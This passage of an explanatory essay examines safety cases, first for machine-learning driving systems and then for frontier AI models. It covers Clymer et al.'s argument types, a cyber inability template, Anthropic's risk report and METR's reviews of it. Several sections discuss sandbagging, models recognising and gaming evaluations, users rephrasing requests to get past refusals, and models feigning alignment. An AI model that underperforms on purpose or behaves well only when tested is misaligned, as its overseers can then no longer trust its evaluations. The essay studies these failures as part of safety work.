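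The public can read this method and Waymo's analyses of its crash record, but not the completed case, which contains the specific claims, the test results behind them, the limits the company considers acceptable, and the counter-arguments with Waymo's answers. After several cars drove into the freeway construction closure, outsiders therefore could not tell whether Waymo had foreseen the problem and accepted the risk, or had missed it. These possibilities would call for different remedies.

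Waymo has commercial reasons to keep its safety case secret, including that competitors could use it. But a description of a good method is weak evidence that a company followed it well. Borg and colleagues also followed a sound method, and only their detailed results reveal the problems with the construction worker and the 3% limit.

### Gaps that an argument can and cannot fill

A safety case solves some of the problems that deep learning causes for standards. Developers can argue that the whole network meets a measurable target, without fully specifying what a pedestrian is or tracing each weight to a requirement. They can also combine tests, reviews and monitors without waiting for a standards committee to decide how much each should count.

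The safety case shows where other problems remain but does not solve them. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions about AMLAS: how to define precise safety targets for a network, how to justify the requirements for data, and how to keep the evidence valid while the system is in use. Filling in a template answers none of them. SMIRK's developers produced 34 documents, datasets and other items for one kind of road, in sunshine, with one pedestrian, and still had to borrow their main target from an example. A city would involve far more conditions, and each would raise the same questions.

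Knowing where the problem lies still helps an assessor make a better decision. Unlike the overall detection rate of 94.4%, the construction worker's results would give the assessor a reason to require training images of people in working clothes, or to exclude roads with roadworks from the operating domain.

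## Can general-purpose AI models be given a safety case?

SMIRK does one job on one kind of road. A general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude answers questions, writes programs and operates other software for millions of people, and its developer cannot predict what they will ask it to do. Since 2024, researchers have tried to extend safety cases to the most capable of these models, known as frontier AI. They have concentrated on catastrophes and mostly left everyday errors aside. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) addresses events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

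### What changes with a general-purpose model

AMLAS begins with a description of the operating domain, but a model open to the public has hardly any limits to describe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats widespread release as the typical setting, with many users free to interact with the system as they like. A developer can prohibit some uses in its terms of service, but can't exclude them as reliably as SMIRK's developers excluded rain from its operating domain.

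For general-purpose models, the hazards also include misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will rephrase the request until the model complies, whereas a pedestrian does not search for clothes that a detector fails to recognise. Because attackers choose their inputs, failure rates measured in ordinary use are weaker evidence of safety. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's refusals, an attacker has to find it only once, even though most users will never come across it.

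Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training. A language model, for example, is trained to predict text but learns to do other things too, and new instructions, tools or further training may bring out more abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this late discovery with conventional engineering, where the specification defines the system's purpose and engineers can look for hazards before they build it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes, so its test results may apply to a version that its customers no longer use.

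Finally, there is no settled safety standard for general-purpose AI models. The makers of a car's braking system can look up what ISO 26262 specifies for each integrity level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers have no comparable source from which to derive detailed safety requirements. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" resemble integrity levels, but each company wrote its own under voluntary commitments.

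### The main proposals

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types.

| Type | What the developer claims | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | The model is more capable than the tests showed |
| Control | The model might be able to, but safeguards prevent it | Someone gets around the safeguards |
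| Trustworthiness | The model could, but it consistently behaves well | The model behaves well only in tests |
| Deference | Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it safe | Those systems are wrong or have the same faults |

Clymer and colleagues also rate sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be, and how well they scale to more capable models. They rate tests for dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong, but weak on scalability. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities they list, such as earning enough money online to keep copying itself. As models improve, developers will therefore lose the easiest argument and have to rely on harder ones.

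The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024. It has worked mainly on detailed templates and sketches for single arguments, including one about cyberattacks and one about control. These let a reader check the reasoning about one danger, but someone still has to show that the list of dangers is complete.

Habli and colleagues at York start from the whole system instead. In 2025 they proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, combines technical and social evidence, and keeps established principles such as attention to context. They intend it to cover both narrow systems and general-purpose models.

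Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises most work on frontier safety cases for starting too late. In it, Feakins and colleagues at York compare this work with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Frontier developers tend to finish training a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and then argue that it is safe because they found none. The paper's own example covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, the argument cites measures taken during development, at release and afterwards.

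This is good advice, and it gives developers more grounds for arguing that a model is safe. For example, they can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. But nobody can calculate how removing certain documents changes what a language model can do, the way engineers can calculate how thickening an engine's fan blade changes the stress on it. The developer still has to test the finished model to find out whether the measure worked.

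### Judging a system without right answers

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies before writing their templates. Many safety arguments were based on a system being no worse than a baseline, with no mention of whether anyone had assured the baseline. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in use. The templates therefore make authors name the comparison, state the quality of the evidence, and list the changes that would require a new assessment.

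One template covers decisions based on thresholds, such as those for the probability of harm or a model's abilities. Developers must state beforehand which thresholds apply and how they will combine them if they conflict. This prevents them from picking a favourable threshold after seeing the results, though it can't show that the threshold was right.

Another template is for tasks with no known right answers. Lee and colleagues apply it to a pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. No official list of correct scores exists, so they claim only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, while a human and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The limit for acceptance was 5%.

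These figures don't fully support the case's claim. If each bid counts once, the difference between the two rates is less than half a bid. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse, so the trial doesn't rule out that the new process is inconsistent twice as often as the old one. The 5% limit would also allow the new process to be inconsistent two-thirds more often than the old one and still pass as "no worse". Consistency also doesn't establish fairness, because a person and a model that both favour polished writing will agree with each other.

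Even so, the example shows that a general-purpose model can have a fairly conventional safety case when it does a single job. The reviewers know which documents the model will receive, what it has to produce and who checks the result. It is much harder to argue that the same model is safe for everyone who might use it.

### The inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument about cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the UK institute and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In simplified form, the argument runs:

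- Claim: releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Claim: the risk from known kinds of attack is acceptable.
    - Claim: the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - Claim: performance with the model stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Evidence: test results.
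      - Claim: the tasks and pass marks reflect real attacks. Evidence: experiments with people, and expert judgement.
      - Claim: the testers drew out everything the model can do. Evidence: records of their methods, and independent review.
    - Similar claims for other combinations of attacker, method and target.
  - Claim: the risk from new kinds of attack is acceptable. Evidence: monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline.

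Developers look for the easiest attacks that would cause serious harm, and assume that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This means they don't have to test every imaginable attack. The test tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can score these exercises because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass marks, researchers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.

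Testers can then give people access to the model and measure how much their scores improve, or let the model attempt the tasks as an agent, with software that allows it to run commands and try again. Goemans and colleagues want both kinds of test, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

Feakins and colleagues notice a weakness in the branch on new kinds of attack, where evidence supports the claim directly, with no argument in between. The evidence is also of a different sort from the rest, because monitoring can only help the developer notice afterwards that a model could do something, and cannot show that it is unable to. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might come too fast for anyone to respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. A developer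 that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

### How the argument can fail

The tests may not draw out the model's full ability. Better instructions, extra tools and further training on examples can raise a model's scores a lot, so Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep trying until more effort brings little improvement. But a developer that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

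Attackers can also try repeatedly, and in hacking it is often obvious when an attempt has worked. Suppose a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than an attacker would, or show that the model also fails at much easier tasks.

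A model can also become more capable after the tests, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it, so Clymer and colleagues recommend a large margin of safety. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone adds to it, but few current models are so far from danger. The margin also shrinks with each new model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a margin that would have lasted a year lasts about six months.

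The hardest failure to detect is a model behaving differently when people test it. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. One defence is to train the model further on examples of successful attacks, which should bring out any hidden ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that this may not work if the examples are poor or the model does not generalise from them. In 2024 they thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. In March 2026, reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment of its behaviour. This resembles a distribution shift between tests and use, except that the model may recognise the difference and respond to it.

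All these failures make a model look less capable than it is, so their effects add up. For some harms, developers can no longer make the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had put very strong biological safeguards on its models because trials of how much the models help with biology had given concerning results (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A developer with such results has to argue instead that its safeguards work.

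### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

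The misalignment section rests on eight claims, most of which fit the types that Clymer and colleagues described. One is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Some concern trustworthiness, including the claim that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Others concern control, such as the claim that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. Another is that the threat analysis is sufficient, which is equivalent to claiming that a hazard log is complete. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

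That limitation bears directly on the "very unlikely" claim, which has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. Anthropic describes what each support shows as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. If such a model would pass the behavioural assessment one time in five, and a well-behaved model would always pass, then after a pass the chance is

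0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If a misaligned model recognises the assessment and always passes, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the assessment includes.

### What the outside reviews found

METR reviewed this section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

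The conclusion therefore depends mostly on inability, the type of argument that Clymer and colleagues expected to stop working as models improve. The reviewers' agreement is useful evidence about the models of July 2026 but gives little reassurance about much more capable ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, so the public could see the criticism only with the company's permission. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers report that they changed some wording and details of method but none of their conclusions. Even with these limits, the report received far more scrutiny than the Nimrod case did from its independent adviser.

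METR had much more access for two documents that it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In the assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

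### What developers commit to

Unlike the safety case for a British offshore platform, Anthropic's risk reports do not need a regulator's acceptance. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of its safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The company may still decide to stop if a report is unconvincing, but the policy no longer requires it to. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

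Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. In the September 2025 version, the company said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical levels, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead uses two reports, one on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal group reviews both and advises the company's leaders. At all three companies, the people who decide whether the argument is good enough work for the developer.

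Outside assessment is starting to cover more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally. Companies are easier to compare in a common assessment than in separate reports where each chooses its own claims.

### The sceptics and the reply

Sceptics argue that safety cases were designed for systems with clear boundaries and hazards that engineers could list. Goemans and colleagues concede much of this. They say that perhaps the central challenge for frontier safety cases is uncertainty about completeness, such as whether developers have found all the relevant routes to harm. Buhl and colleagues also do not claim that their own sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems.

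Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. This is close to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing cases written at the end of development, and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start. But the Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of the method, so more expertise in safety engineering would not necessarily prevent the problem.

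Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) thinks that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. Companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour or only taught it to pass them.

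The size of the possible harm is also a problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk. They suggest the ALARP principle, but ALARP weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and no precaution is too expensive if the harm is infinite. Somebody has to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable before the principle can help, and no engineering standard gives that figure.

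The best reply to the sceptics is that developers already release models on the basis of unstated arguments, usually that the models are not capable enough to do serious harm. Goemans and colleagues expect that writing such an argument down will show people exactly where they disagree. METR's October review supports this. Because Anthropic had stated its claims about capabilities, behaviour and safeguards separately, the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A bare statement that the risk was low would have given them much less to examine.
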